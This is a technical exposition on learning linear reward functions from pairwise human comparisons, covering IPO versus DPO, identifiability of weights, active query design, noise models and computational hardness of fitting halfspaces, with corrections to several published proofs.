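Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a replacement for DPO. IPO replaces the unbounded reward in the objective with the probability that the policy's reply beats a reply drawn from a comparison distribution μ, and keeps the same KL penalty. Because this probability cannot exceed 1, the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from π_ref. With two options, one of which always wins, and uniform μ and π_ref, the IPO policy chooses the winner with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5/τ)). This is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1. DPO would converge to 100% in all three cases.

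In training, IPO compares how much the policy favours the winner over the loser with how much the reference policy does. Its loss for a pair is

(log(π(winner)/π(loser)) − log(π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser)) − 1/(2τ))².

The target is finite, and overshooting it raises the loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this squared term as restoring the regularisation that DPO loses by dropping the reward model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO in one version of its training method, partly because bounded preferences cannot overwhelm the KL penalty.

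*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO is least-squares regression on the difference vectors when the log-probabilities are linear in the features. Every comparison has the same target gap, and the weights have a closed-form solution when the difference vectors span the feature space.

This regression can misrank noise-free data, unlike a method that looks for consistent weights. With a target gap of 1, the weights (20, 10) fit the three comparisons exactly. A fourth comparison, in which the winner leads by 0.5 on both features, provides no information about the true weights, because all permitted weights already rank it correctly. But (20, 10) gives it a gap of 15, far above the target, so adding it lowers the least-squares weights to about (2.19, 0.07), which misrank the second comparison.

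The reference policy can cause errors too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that reaching IPO's target does not always make the winner more likely than the loser. If the reference model gives the loser ten times the winner's probability, the target must exceed log 10, or about 2.3, for the winner to become more likely. That requires τ below about 0.22. At τ = 0.5, a model with zero loss on the pair still produces the loser 3.7 times as often as the winner.

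*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between two replies' probabilities, not the policy's overall distance from the reference. Azar and colleagues themselves give an example in which the data compare only two of three possible replies. Any probability for the third then gives the same loss, as long as the first two keep the right ratio. Their proof of a unique solution therefore assumes that the comparisons cover every reply the reference model can produce.

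IPO's scale does not measure strength of preference either. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the effect of the reference policy from that of the sampling distribution μ. Suppose a always beats b, and both always beat c. The objective of Azar and colleagues then raises the log-odds of a over b, relative to the reference, by (μ(a) + μ(b))/(2τ). At τ = 1, the increase is 0.33 if the developer samples all three options equally often and 0.1 if c makes up 80% of the samples, although people's preference for a over b is the same in both cases.

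## Predicting comparisons without recovering the weights

The halfspace theorem guarantees low prediction error for every distribution of pairs. No such guarantee is possible for estimation error, the distance between the learned and the true weights. Ge and colleagues prove this with a distribution that makes prediction trivial but leaves the weights completely unknown.

### Pairs in which one option is better on every feature

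Suppose the second option in every pair is better than the first on every feature, so that all entries of Δ are positive. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so w·Δ is always positive and every label is 1. A learner can predict these labels without any data, but it can't recover the weights from them, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same labels as (0.7, 0.3).

The proof compares two weight vectors, each with all its weight on a different feature. They are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 away from one of them, which is a squared error of at least 1/2. The learner sees the same labels whichever vector is the true one, so its estimates follow the same distribution in both cases. For at least one of the two vectors, its squared error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. More comparisons do not help, because they only add labels of 1.

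The theorem is stated for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, but the proof covers only values below 1/2, and the wider claim is false. With two features, a learner that always answers (0.5, 0.5) never has a squared error above 1/2, so it meets any ε above 1/2 without using comparisons. A learner can also meet a large δ by guessing. If it picks the first weight at random from 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, its guess is within 1/6 of the true weight at least a third of the time, which meets ε = 0.06 and δ = 2/3. The main conclusion still holds, because PAC learning also requires success for small ε and δ.

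Such a distribution is extreme. If six features vary independently and continuously, one option is better on all six in only one pair out of 32. Developers get closer to it when they pair very good replies with very bad ones. The good reply then usually wins on most features, so people's choices give little information about how they trade one feature against another.

The guarantee for prediction also holds only for pairs like those in the training data. If the true weights are (1, 0) and the learned weights are (0, 1), the prediction error is 0% on pairs where one option is better on both features, but 100% on pairs where each option is better on one feature.

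### Features that take few values

Weights can stay uncertain even when the pairs involve trade-offs. With two yes-or-no features, each entry of Δ is −1, 0 or 1, so the only possible trade is one feature for the other. The cut for that trade is at a = 0.5, where a is again the weight on the first feature. Even unlimited noise-free comparisons would show only whether a is above or below 0.5. In general, comparisons narrow a to a single point only if their cuts fall arbitrarily close to that point on both sides.

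With three yes-or-no features, the weights (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) and (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) rank every possible pair identically, so no comparison between two definite outcomes could show which set is right. A hospital that published the first set would tell patients that the first criterion counts more than twice as much as the third, but under the second set the two count nearly equally.

### Differences that never appear in the data

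Some ambiguities remain no matter how finely the features vary. One is the scale of w, which is set by the convention that the weights sum to 1.

Comparisons provide no evidence about the weights of features that both options share, such as features of the prompt alone, because these features cancel. The prompt can still affect which option is preferred. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give an example in which the ideal level of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing. A linear reward can represent this with features that multiply conciseness and its square by an indicator that is 1 for summaries and 0 otherwise. These products can differ between two summaries of the same text, so comparisons can provide evidence about their weights.

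*ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong preferences are, similarly notes that learned scores are comparable only between items or features that the training comparisons connect. If a dataset compares poems only with poems and summaries only with summaries, it cannot show whether a particular poem should score higher than a particular summary.

More generally, suppose u·Δ = 0 for some vector u and every pair in the data. Then w and w + cu give every pair the same score gap for any number c. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example in which the only two options have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both have the same first feature, so its weight doesn't affect the comparison. Perfectly correlated features cause the same problem. If the difference in length between two replies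 always equals the difference in detail, Δ has equal entries for those features, and the data can determine only the sum of their weights.

A dataset with fewer comparisons than features always has at least one such direction u. Noisy answers do not help, because the score gaps are the same.

### Partial identifiability

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives one definition that covers these ambiguities. It treats a source of data as a function f that maps the true reward to everything unlimited data would reveal. Rewards with the same output cannot be distinguished using that source, so f sorts all possible rewards into groups. The true reward is only partially identifiable if its group contains other rewards.

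Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues represent the application as a second function, g, such as one that maps a reward to its best policy. The data are sufficient for that application if g gives the same output for all rewards in the same group.

For noise-free comparisons drawn from P, f returns the correct label for every pair that P can produce. Predicting those labels is an application with g = f, so ambiguity in the data cannot harm it. Estimating the weights, however, succeeds only if every group contains a single weight vector. When one option always wins on every feature, all the permitted weight vectors belong to the same group, so the comparisons cannot distinguish between them.

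Skalse and colleagues mostly study rewards for sequences of actions, without assuming that the reward is linear in known features. They show that noise-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, not the distances between their rewards. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 put three outcomes in the same order as rewards of 0, 2 and 3. But an even chance of the best or worst outcome is worth 1.5 on average, which is more than the middle outcome in the first case and less in the second. Noise-free comparisons may therefore not be enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

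Linearity removes much of this ambiguity, since stretching some parts of a linear reward more than others usually produces a reward that is no longer linear in the same features. Comparisons between gambles remove more. According to Skalse and colleagues, preferences between gambles over whole trajectories determine the reward except for its scale, its values on steps that can never occur, and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a function of the situation. If Φ has the same value in every starting situation, the intermediate terms cancel and every trajectory's total changes by the same constant.

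Gambles would also solve the problem with yes-or-no features. If a person judges a gamble by its expected reward, the gamble is equivalent to an option with averaged features. Someone with weights (0.7, 0.3) prefers a probability p of gaining the first feature to gaining the second for certain when 0.7p > 0.3, or when p is above about 0.43. Varying p locates that threshold, and the threshold gives the weights. This assumes that people evaluate gambles consistently, which is stronger than assuming noise-free answers about definite outcomes.

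### When accurate predictions imply accurate weights

If difference vectors point equally often in every direction, a low prediction error does imply that the learned weights point in nearly the right direction. Let θ be the angle between ŵ and w*. With two features, each weight vector has a boundary line perpendicular to it, and these lines also meet at the angle θ. The two weight vectors disagree about Δ only if it falls in one of the two wedges between the lines. Together the wedges cover 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so

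e₁ = θ/π.

The formula holds for any number of features because only the part of Δ in the plane containing ŵ and w* affects the two classifications, and its direction is also uniform. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact for points spread uniformly over a sphere.

The weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) point 23.2° and 33.7° away from the first axis. The angle between them is about 10.5°, so they disagree on 5.8% of pairs if the difference vectors are spread evenly over all directions. This matches the figure calculated earlier for options with independent, uniformly distributed features, whose difference vectors are only approximately evenly spread.

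The formula also bounds the error in the weights, given the prediction error. A prediction error of 1% means an angle of 1.8° between the learned and true weight vectors. If both vectors have length 1, the distance between them is at most 0.031. Zilberstein and colleagues note that switching to weights that sum to 1 can multiply this distance by up to the square root of the number of features. With six features, the distance is therefore at most 0.077.

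The formula needs adjusting when some features vary more than others. If the entries of Δ are independent and normally distributed around zero, each weight must first be multiplied by the standard deviation of its entry. If differences in accuracy are typically ten times as large as differences in brevity, the vectors (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) become (0.7, 0.03) and (0.6, 0.04), which are only 1.4° apart. They now disagree on less than 0.8% of pairs, so a learner with 1% prediction error could have found either. Rescaling the features does not help, because the weights change to compensate.

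### What the frequency of answers reveals

Noise makes prediction harder, but the right kind of noise can make the weights easier to recover. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p that the second option wins determines the score gap:

w*·Δ = log(p/(1 − p)).

In a pair with Δ = (0.5, 0.1), the second option is better on both features, so a noise-free label gives no information about the weights. But with Bradley–Terry noise and true weights (0.7, 0.3), the gap is 0.38 and the second option wins 59.4% of the time. A learner who knows this frequency can solve 0.5a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.38 to find the first weight, a = 0.7.

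Estimating the frequency takes many answers, though. For a standard error of 0.05 in a, the learner needs about 10,400 independent answers to this pair. If all score gaps are multiplied by β = 10, about 1,170 are enough, because a change in a then shifts the frequency more. At β = 100, the worse option would practically never win, so the learner would again see only one label. The pair is therefore most informative when the noise is moderate.

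Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for trajectories. Bradley–Terry comparisons of all possible trajectory fragments determine the reward exactly, apart from the reward for impossible steps, while noise-free comparisons leave at least its scale undetermined. Skalse and colleagues stress that the Bradley–Terry result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data.

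That dependence is a serious weakness, because nobody knows the precise form of human error. If β is unknown, a winning frequency of 59.4% fits both a = 0.7 with β = 1 and a = 0.225 with β = 2. More pairs can resolve this if β is the same for all of them. But people may pay closer attention to some differences than to others, or choose one option by default. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if both attention and defaults can vary from pair to pair, any reward can explain any set of answer frequencies. Even without defaults, varying attention can account for the size of every preference, so the frequencies show only which option has the higher score, which is the same information that noise-free labels provide.

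### The bound of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

If the Bradley–Terry model does hold with a known scale, Zhu and colleagues give a bound on the error of the weights that fit the answers best. They summarise the pairs in the data by the matrix

Σ = (1/n) × (Δ₁Δ₁ᵀ + … + ΔₙΔₙᵀ),

which is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors when their average is zero. If Σ is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

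√((ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w*)) ≤ C × √((m + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where C is a constant and γ depends on how large the score gaps can be. The left side is the typical error in the score gap over the training pairs, more precisely its root mean square. The bound therefore controls how well the learner knows the gaps. It controls the weights only as far as the pairs make errors in the weights visible.

If the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is κ, the ordinary distance between ŵ and w* is at most the right side divided by √κ. For independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1, κ is about 1/6 regardless of how many there are. If two such features have a correlation of 0.99, κ falls to about 1/600, and the learner needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The comparisons then give little information about how weight is split between those two features. Errors in the split barely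 affect predictions on pairs like those in the training data, but they matter to anyone who wants to know which feature people care about.

When the data never vary in some direction, κ is zero and the bound does not constrain the weights in that direction. Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ and a matching term to the right side of the inequality. This makes the inequality valid, but the data still provide no evidence about those weights.

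The factor γ links the bound to the noise-free case. Zhu and colleagues define it as 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), where L is the greatest length of a feature vector and B is the greatest length allowed for the weights. The factor 1/γ² rises from about 26 at LB = 1 to about 485 million at LB = 10, so the guarantee disappears as the possible gaps grow and answers become more predictable. Ge and colleagues include γ in the constant when they quote the bound, which hides this dependence.

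Ge and colleagues also extend the bound to other kinds of noise. They require F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) to stay above a positive constant for every gap z, where F(z) is the probability that an option leading by z wins. As stated, this condition excludes even the Bradley–Terry model, because the expression shrinks to zero as the gap grows. But the proof requires the condition only for gaps that can occur, which lie between −1 and 1 when the weights sum to 1.

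#### Measuring coverage on real preference data

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, generalise the smallest eigenvalue to a quantity they call connectivity. For any two candidate rewards, they divide how much the rewards' score gaps differ on the training pairs by how much the rewards differ on the test options. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. A low value means that two rewards can have similar score gaps on the training pairs and still differ on the test options.

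They trained four linear rewards on frozen activations from Llama 3.1 8B, each using 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They then tested all four on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, with labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
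| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, which emphasise safety, gave the lowest accuracy. But four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and PKU-SafeRLHF had slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues got clearer evidence from a synthetic experiment in which they kept the true reward fixed and varied how the losing options were chosen. Both extremely easy and extremely hard losing options lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

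### Learning from chosen questions

With two features, a learner that chooses its own comparisons can find a by bisection. Its first question has Δ = (0.5, −0.5), which puts the cut at 0.5. If the true value is 0.7, the person prefers the second option, which shows that a is above 0.5. The next question, Δ = (0.25, −0.75), puts the cut at 0.75, and the answer shows that a is below it. The third cut is at 0.625. Each answer halves the interval that contains a, so after ten questions its length is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. With random pairs of options whose features are independent and uniform, reaching that length takes about 3,700 comparisons on average.

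Ge and colleagues extend this to m features. The algorithm bisects along each of the m − 1 dimensions of the permitted weights in turn until w* lies inside a cube with sides of 2ε/√(m − 1). The centre of such a cube is at most ε away from any point in it, so the centre serves as the estimate. More features require a smaller cube, since a cube's diagonal grows with the number of dimensions. The total is

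O(m log(√m/ε))

questions. For six features and a distance of 0.05, exact halving takes about 25, five for each of the five dimensions.

No method can do much better, since Zilberstein and colleagues prove that at least on the order of m log(1/ε) questions are necessary. Each answer provides little information, and there are many weight vectors to distinguish. In simulations by Mirenzi and Admoni with 10 to 30 features, a learner that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 questions per feature before its possible weights had an average cosine of 0.8 with the true weights. That is a much looser target than a distance of 0.05, but the number of questions grew in proportion to the number of features, as the theory predicts.

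#### Constructing the options

Bisection requires pairs with a prescribed Δ, so the learner must construct options with prescribed features. Ge and colleagues assume that the feature map φ can be inverted to any desired precision. Their algorithm keeps the first option fixed at x = 0 and adds all of Δ to its features to get those of the second. An informative Δ has negative entries, so if φ(0) is zero, the second option would need negative features, which their definitions don't allow. Splitting Δ between the two options, as in the reduction from halfspaces to comparisons, avoids this problem.

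Inventing options is often easy for hand-chosen features, because people can judge a table of outcomes even if it describes an impossible policy. Zilberstein and colleagues showed participants hypothetical results of a heart allocation system, such as 9.7 versus 10.4 life years gained per donor, without checking that any real policy could achieve them.

For a language model, the features may be thousands of activations, and there may be no text that produces the required values. Any text that a program does find may be gibberish. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) acknowledges this old objection to constructed questions. It also shows that, for some kinds of classifier, the error can shrink exponentially with the number of constructed questions, while a learner restricted to a fixed pool of examples needs a number of questions proportional to 1/ε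 to reach error ε.

Choosing from existing pairs is the practical alternative, but the pool limits how precisely the learner can know the weights. With 1,000 random pairs in the two-feature case, about 500 involve a trade-off. A learner can sort these by their cuts and determine all their answers with about nine questions. This narrows a to an interval about 0.004 wide, the same as asking about all 1,000 pairs would. If one option in every pair is better on both features, no choice of pairs helps the learner narrow a.

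For Bradley–Terry answers, Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair with the largest value of Δᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where λ is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. The value is large when Δ points in a direction that earlier pairs barely covered. Unlike bisection, this rule does not use the answers, so a developer can select a whole batch of pairs before collecting any.

#### Questions that become too close to call

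Bisection produces harder and harder questions. By the tenth question in the two-feature example, the score gap is below 0.001, and few people could reliably tell which option they prefer. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people give unreliable answers both when two options are nearly identical and when they are too different to compare easily. Their method accounts for this when constructing questions.

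A single wrong answer can ruin a bisection. If the person answers the first question incorrectly, the learner concludes that a is at most 0.5. Even if all later answers are correct, the estimate only approaches 0.5, which is still 0.2 away from the true value.

Zilberstein and colleagues compared the bisection algorithm with their own method in simulations with six features. Their method first cuts through the middle of the remaining weights and then eliminates hypothetical outcomes that could not be the person's favourite. Without noise, bisection needed about as few questions as their method, while random questions failed to reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. With random errors added to the scores, bisection deteriorated more than any other method, and their method had 30% less error. In their study of real participants, their method stopped after between 17 and 74 questions.

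Ge and colleagues propose asking each question many times and using the majority answer. If the answers are almost evenly split, w* must be close to the cut, so the algorithm stops searching in that dimension. This works if errors are independent, but someone who misreads a question may misread it the same way every time.

It also takes many answers. For two features, a distance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires more than 100,000 repetitions of each question under Bradley–Terry noise with β = 1. The formula does not support their conclusion that choosing questions still needs far fewer answers than learning from random pairs. A small lead of z raises the chance of winning to only about z/4 above one half, so the number of repetitions grows in proportion to (m − 1)/ε². The bound for random pairs also grows in proportion to 1/ε² when their difference vectors cover every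 direction well.

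## What happens when labels are noisy or no linear reward fits them

Repeating a question helps least when two options are almost equally good, because each answer is then close to a coin flip. Ge and colleagues use this fact to show that linear rewards are not efficiently PAC learnable from random pairs if the second option wins with probability F(w*·Δ) and F is continuous at zero. This holds even when the learner only has to predict the true ranking. F is continuous at zero in both the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic function.

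### Near-ties defeat any fixed number of comparisons

The proof needs only one pair of options. Suppose every comparison has Δ = (0.0001, −0.0001), and the true weights are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The score gap is 0.0001 in the first case and −0.0001 in the second, so under the Bradley–Terry model the better option wins with probability 0.500025. After a million independent answers, the better option leads by 50 on average, but chance typically shifts the lead by about 1,000. The majority is right only 52% of the time, and no other method does better in both cases. Being right 95% of the time takes about 1.1 billion answers.

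Ge and colleagues choose a pair whose answers differ from a coin flip by at most exp(−1/ε), and conclude that the number of comparisons grows exponentially in 1/ε. But this gap need not depend on ε. For any number n of comparisons a learner fixes in advance, a gap of 0.1/√n leaves the majority right only 52% of the time. So no finite number of comparisons works for every distribution, and linear rewards are not PAC learnable under such noise, efficiently or otherwise.

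Rounding the features does not solve this problem, because very different options can still nearly tie under some weights. With true weights (0.50005, 0.49995), the vector (1, −1) also has a gap of 0.0001. The problem does depend on continuity, however. If people answered every comparison correctly 90% of the time, however close the options, the majority of three answers would be right 97% of the time.

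### Weighting mistakes by the gap

Prediction error counts every misranked pair equally, even when the two scores differ by only 0.0001 and the mistake may not matter much. A different measure assigns each misranked pair an error equal to its score difference, |w*·Δ|, and assigns zero to all other pairs. The impossibility result does not hold under this measure.

If ŵ misranks a pair, ŵ·Δ and w*·Δ have opposite signs, so

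|w*·Δ| ≤ |ŵ·Δ − w*·Δ|.

The average charge is therefore at most the average error in the score gap. Under Bradley–Terry noise with a known scale, Zhu and colleagues' bound guarantees that this error shrinks on the training pairs as comparisons accumulate, even if the pairs don't reveal all the weights. The error shrinks at the same rate on fresh pairs.

This reply suits a recommender, which loses little by showing the second-best film, but it is less reassuring for a hospital. When two transplant candidates are nearly tied, choosing either one makes little difference to the policy's own score. But a learner that breaks all such ties in favour of the same kind of patient changes which patients receive hearts.

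### Flip rates that stay below one half

The simplest kind of noise flips every label with the same probability η, which is below one half. The learner cannot observe its prediction error e₁, but it can observe how often its predictions disagree with the labels, and

disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)e₁.

With η = 10%, weights that disagree with 14% of labels have a prediction error of 5%. The weights that fit the noisy labels best also predict the true ranking best. Polynomial-time algorithms for this case have existed since the 1990s.

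Real error rates vary from one comparison to the next. Bounded noise, also called Massart noise, allows any variation as long as no pair has a flip rate above some limit η̄ below one half. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that needs on the order of 1/(γ²ε²) comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors, when no score gap is smaller than γ. This matches the best efficient algorithms for constant flip rates. Noise-free labels need only about 1/(γ²ε). With γ = ε = 0.05 and constants ignored, that is 160,000 comparisons against 8,000. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) notes that a learner with unlimited computing time would need essentially the noise-free number if η̄ stays well below one half, so most of the extra comparisons are there to keep the computation fast.

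The guarantee is also weaker than it looks because it depends on the worst flip rate, η̄, rather than the average. These algorithms are guaranteed to disagree with at most a share η̄ + ε of the labels. Suppose η̄ is 10%, the average flip rate is 2% and ε is 1%. The learner may then disagree with 11% of labels, which is compatible with misranking about 11% of pairs. If a few hard comparisons have a flip rate of 40%, the bound rises to 41% of all labels, which puts almost no limit on errors in the easy comparisons.

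Achieving an error rate close to the average flip rate is much harder. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) reports that learning halfspaces without assumptions about the distribution is computationally intractable under both Massart and adversarial noise.

### Response times and near-ties

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, connect bounded noise to a model of how people decide. In the drift diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold at b or −b, and the evidence drifts at a speed equal to the score gap. The resulting choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2b, so the flip rate is

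1 / (1 + exp(2b|w*·Δ|)).

They describe this as Massart noise, which is correct only if the score gaps have a minimum size, since the flip rate tends to one half as the gap tends to zero. Their guarantee allows for arbitrarily small gaps. For any γ and a fixed b, on the order of m log(1/δ)/(εγ²) comparisons with recorded response times bring the prediction error down to ε plus the share of pairs with gaps below γ. The example with a million answers suggests that this added error from near-ties is unavoidable.

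Response times help because people take longer over close choices. If the choice is coded as 1 or −1, the expected choice divided by the expected response time equals the score gap divided by b. If there is a minimum score gap, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², provided the drift diffusion model is right.

The researchers tested the method on 100 people who chose between a sum of money now and ten dollars later. For each person, they fitted a model to 100 choices and predicted about 40 more. The average error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without. These are errors in predicting actual choices, so they include the person's own inconsistency. For almost 90% of people, using response times also raised the estimated discount factor, which describes how they trade off money against delay.

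### Tsybakov noise and well-spread data

Theorem 2 relies on a distribution that consists entirely of near-ties. Ordinary data contain some near-ties too, but usually not many. The Tsybakov condition makes this precise by requiring, for constants A > 0 and α between 0 and 1, that

Pr(flip rate ≥ ½ − t) ≤ A × t^(α/(1−α))

for every t up to one half. The flip rate may come arbitrarily close to one half, but only on a share of pairs that shrinks as a power of t.

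If answers follow a Bradley–Terry model with β = 10 and true weights (0.7, 0.3), and the options' features are independent and uniform, the flip rate exceeds 40% on about 10% of pairs and 49% on about 1%. When the threshold is ten times closer to 50%, about a tenth as many pairs exceed it, which corresponds to α = ½.

Finding an efficient algorithm for this kind of noise was a long-standing open problem. *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) gave one whose running time was slightly more than polynomial in 1/ε, and *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) reached polynomial time within months. Both require well-behaved data. In the version that Ge and colleagues use, the density of any three-dimensional projection must stay below some limit everywhere and above some positive limit near the origin, and large values must be exponentially rare.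 Isotropic log-concave distributions such as the normal meet these conditions, but yes-or-no features don't because they concentrate probability on a few points.

#### Checking Theorem 4

Theorem 4 of Ge and colleagues applies this result to comparisons. The proof has to show that small score gaps are rare, and the printed argument does not do so. It bounds the probability of a gap below h by

8Uh³ + exp(1 − h/r),

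where U is the greatest density of a three-dimensional projection and r describes how fast the tails fall. As h shrinks to zero, the second term rises to e, or about 2.7, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The trouble comes from drawing a box of half-width h in all three directions. When h is small, nearly all the data lie outside the box in the other two directions, and the bound has to count them.

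This step works with a wider box, which still has half-width h in the direction of the score gap but has half-width r ln(1/h) in the other two directions. The probability of falling inside the box is at most U times its volume, or 8Ur²h ln²(1/h), and the probability of falling outside it in either of the other two directions is at most 2eh. The sum of these bounds shrinks to zero only slightly more slowly than h, so the Tsybakov condition holds for every α below ½.

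Three other steps need correction:

- The proof measures the pair along the direction (w*, w*), which gives the sum of the two scores. Two options that each score 0.6 have a sum of 1.2 and a gap of zero. The direction (−w*, w*) gives the gap.
- The theorem asks for an isotropic distribution of features, but features between 0 and 1 cannot be centred on zero unless they are all zero. The assumption can apply to the difference vectors instead, after rescaling.
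- The condition on the noise, that F⁻¹(ζ) lies below some polynomial for ζ up to ½, holds for every F, because F⁻¹ is never positive there. What the proof needs is for the gap at which the flip rate reaches ½ − t to shrink at least as fast as a power of t. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, that gap is at most 4.4t for t up to ¼, so the model passes.

With these repairs, the conclusion holds for Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller noise on well-spread data. Unlike the bound of Zhu and colleagues, it doesn't require the learner to know the formula for the noise. However, the number of comparisons needed is a polynomial of unspecified degree, so developers can't use the theorem to work out how many to collect.

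### Consistent answers that no linear reward fits

All these noise models assume that some linear reward gives the true ranking and that people sometimes depart from it. But labels can disagree with every linear reward even when nobody has made a mistake, as with the person who cared only whether a patient had dependents. A judge who rejects every reply containing a factual error and otherwise prefers the shorter one is equally consistent, but their choices may not fit any weighted sum of error count and length.

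Pooling answers from several people causes the same problem. Suppose one person has weights (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and both answer without noise. They agree when one option is better on both features and disagree when each option is better on one (a trade-off). Suppose also that the features are independent and uniform, and that a developer sends each comparison to one of the two people at random. Half the pairs are then trade-offs, and any permitted weights mispredict half the labels on those pairs. Every permitted reward therefore has the same 25% error, so the labels give no basis for choosing among these rewards.

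If 60% of the labels come from people with weights (1, 0), those weights fit best, with an error of 20%. Relative to them, the labels look exactly as if they had Massart noise, with a flip rate of 40% on trade-offs and zero elsewhere. An algorithm designed for such noise would treat the minority's preferences as labeling errors. Bradley–Terry training instead gives both features positive weight, so its reward matches neither group's weights.

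Asking the same person to compare the same pair again distinguishes noise from disagreement, because noise makes a person's own answers vary, whereas disagreement only makes answers differ between people. A dataset with one answer per pair and no record of who gave it is not enough to tell them apart.

With more groups, even the majority's answers may not fit any halfspace, because they can form a cycle, as in the earlier vote among three rewards.

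### The difficulty of finding the best-fitting halfspace

When no weights fit every label, a natural aim is to find the weights with the fewest errors, which learning theorists call agnostic learning. A number of comparisons proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for the best weights on the sample to be nearly the best overall, but those weights are hard to compute. Linear programming no longer works because its constraints contradict one another, and the developer does not know which to drop.

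Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2006 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace that fits 51% of the labels, even when some halfspace fits 99% of them. Their result covers algorithms that return a halfspace, which includes any algorithm that learns a linear reward.

Later results also cover algorithms that may return any predictor. Amit Daniely proved one in 2016 by assuming a variant of Uriel Feige's hypothesis that random instances of the logic problem 3-SAT are hard. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) reaches the same conclusion by assuming that it is hard to find short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. If that problem is hard enough, no polynomial-time algorithm does noticeably better than a coin flip in the worst case, even when the best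 halfspace's error shrinks to zero as the number of features grows. An efficient method exists when that error is at most on the order of (log m)/m.

#### Well-spread data

Learning is easier when the data are well spread, but high accuracy still takes a lot of computation. For normally distributed data, Tiegel cites an algorithm that gets within ε of the best halfspace's error rate in time m^O(1/ε²), and proves that the exponent must grow at nearly that rate. The running time is polynomial for any fixed ε, but at ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, up to a constant factor.

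Comparisons need halfspaces through the origin, which earlier hardness results for normal data did not necessarily cover. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) covers them. It shows that if learning with errors (LWE) is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within 1/(log m)^(1/2+c) of the best such halfspace's error, for any c > 0. LWE is the problem of telling noisy linear equations with a hidden solution from random ones.

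This limit shrinks very slowly as the number of features, m, grows. For 4,096 features, 1/√(ln m) is still about 0.35, so the theorem, which is asymptotic in m, does not establish how hard it is to come within five percentage points at that size.

For log-concave data, Huang and Juba cite an efficient algorithm whose error is still at most a constant times opt, the error of the best halfspace. They also cite a proof that minimising a convex loss cannot achieve this, even for normal data. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so the standard training method lacks this guarantee. The shortfall grows only like √(log(1/opt)), which is about 2 when opt is 1%.

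#### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions with at most three variables each, takes exponential time. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Many hardness results in computer science relied on it, but the ones above do not.

The new algorithms also do not refute their assumptions. The 2006 result assumes only P ≠ NP. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that this question remains open because the new running time is sub-exponential, not polynomial. Feige's hypothesis likewise rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

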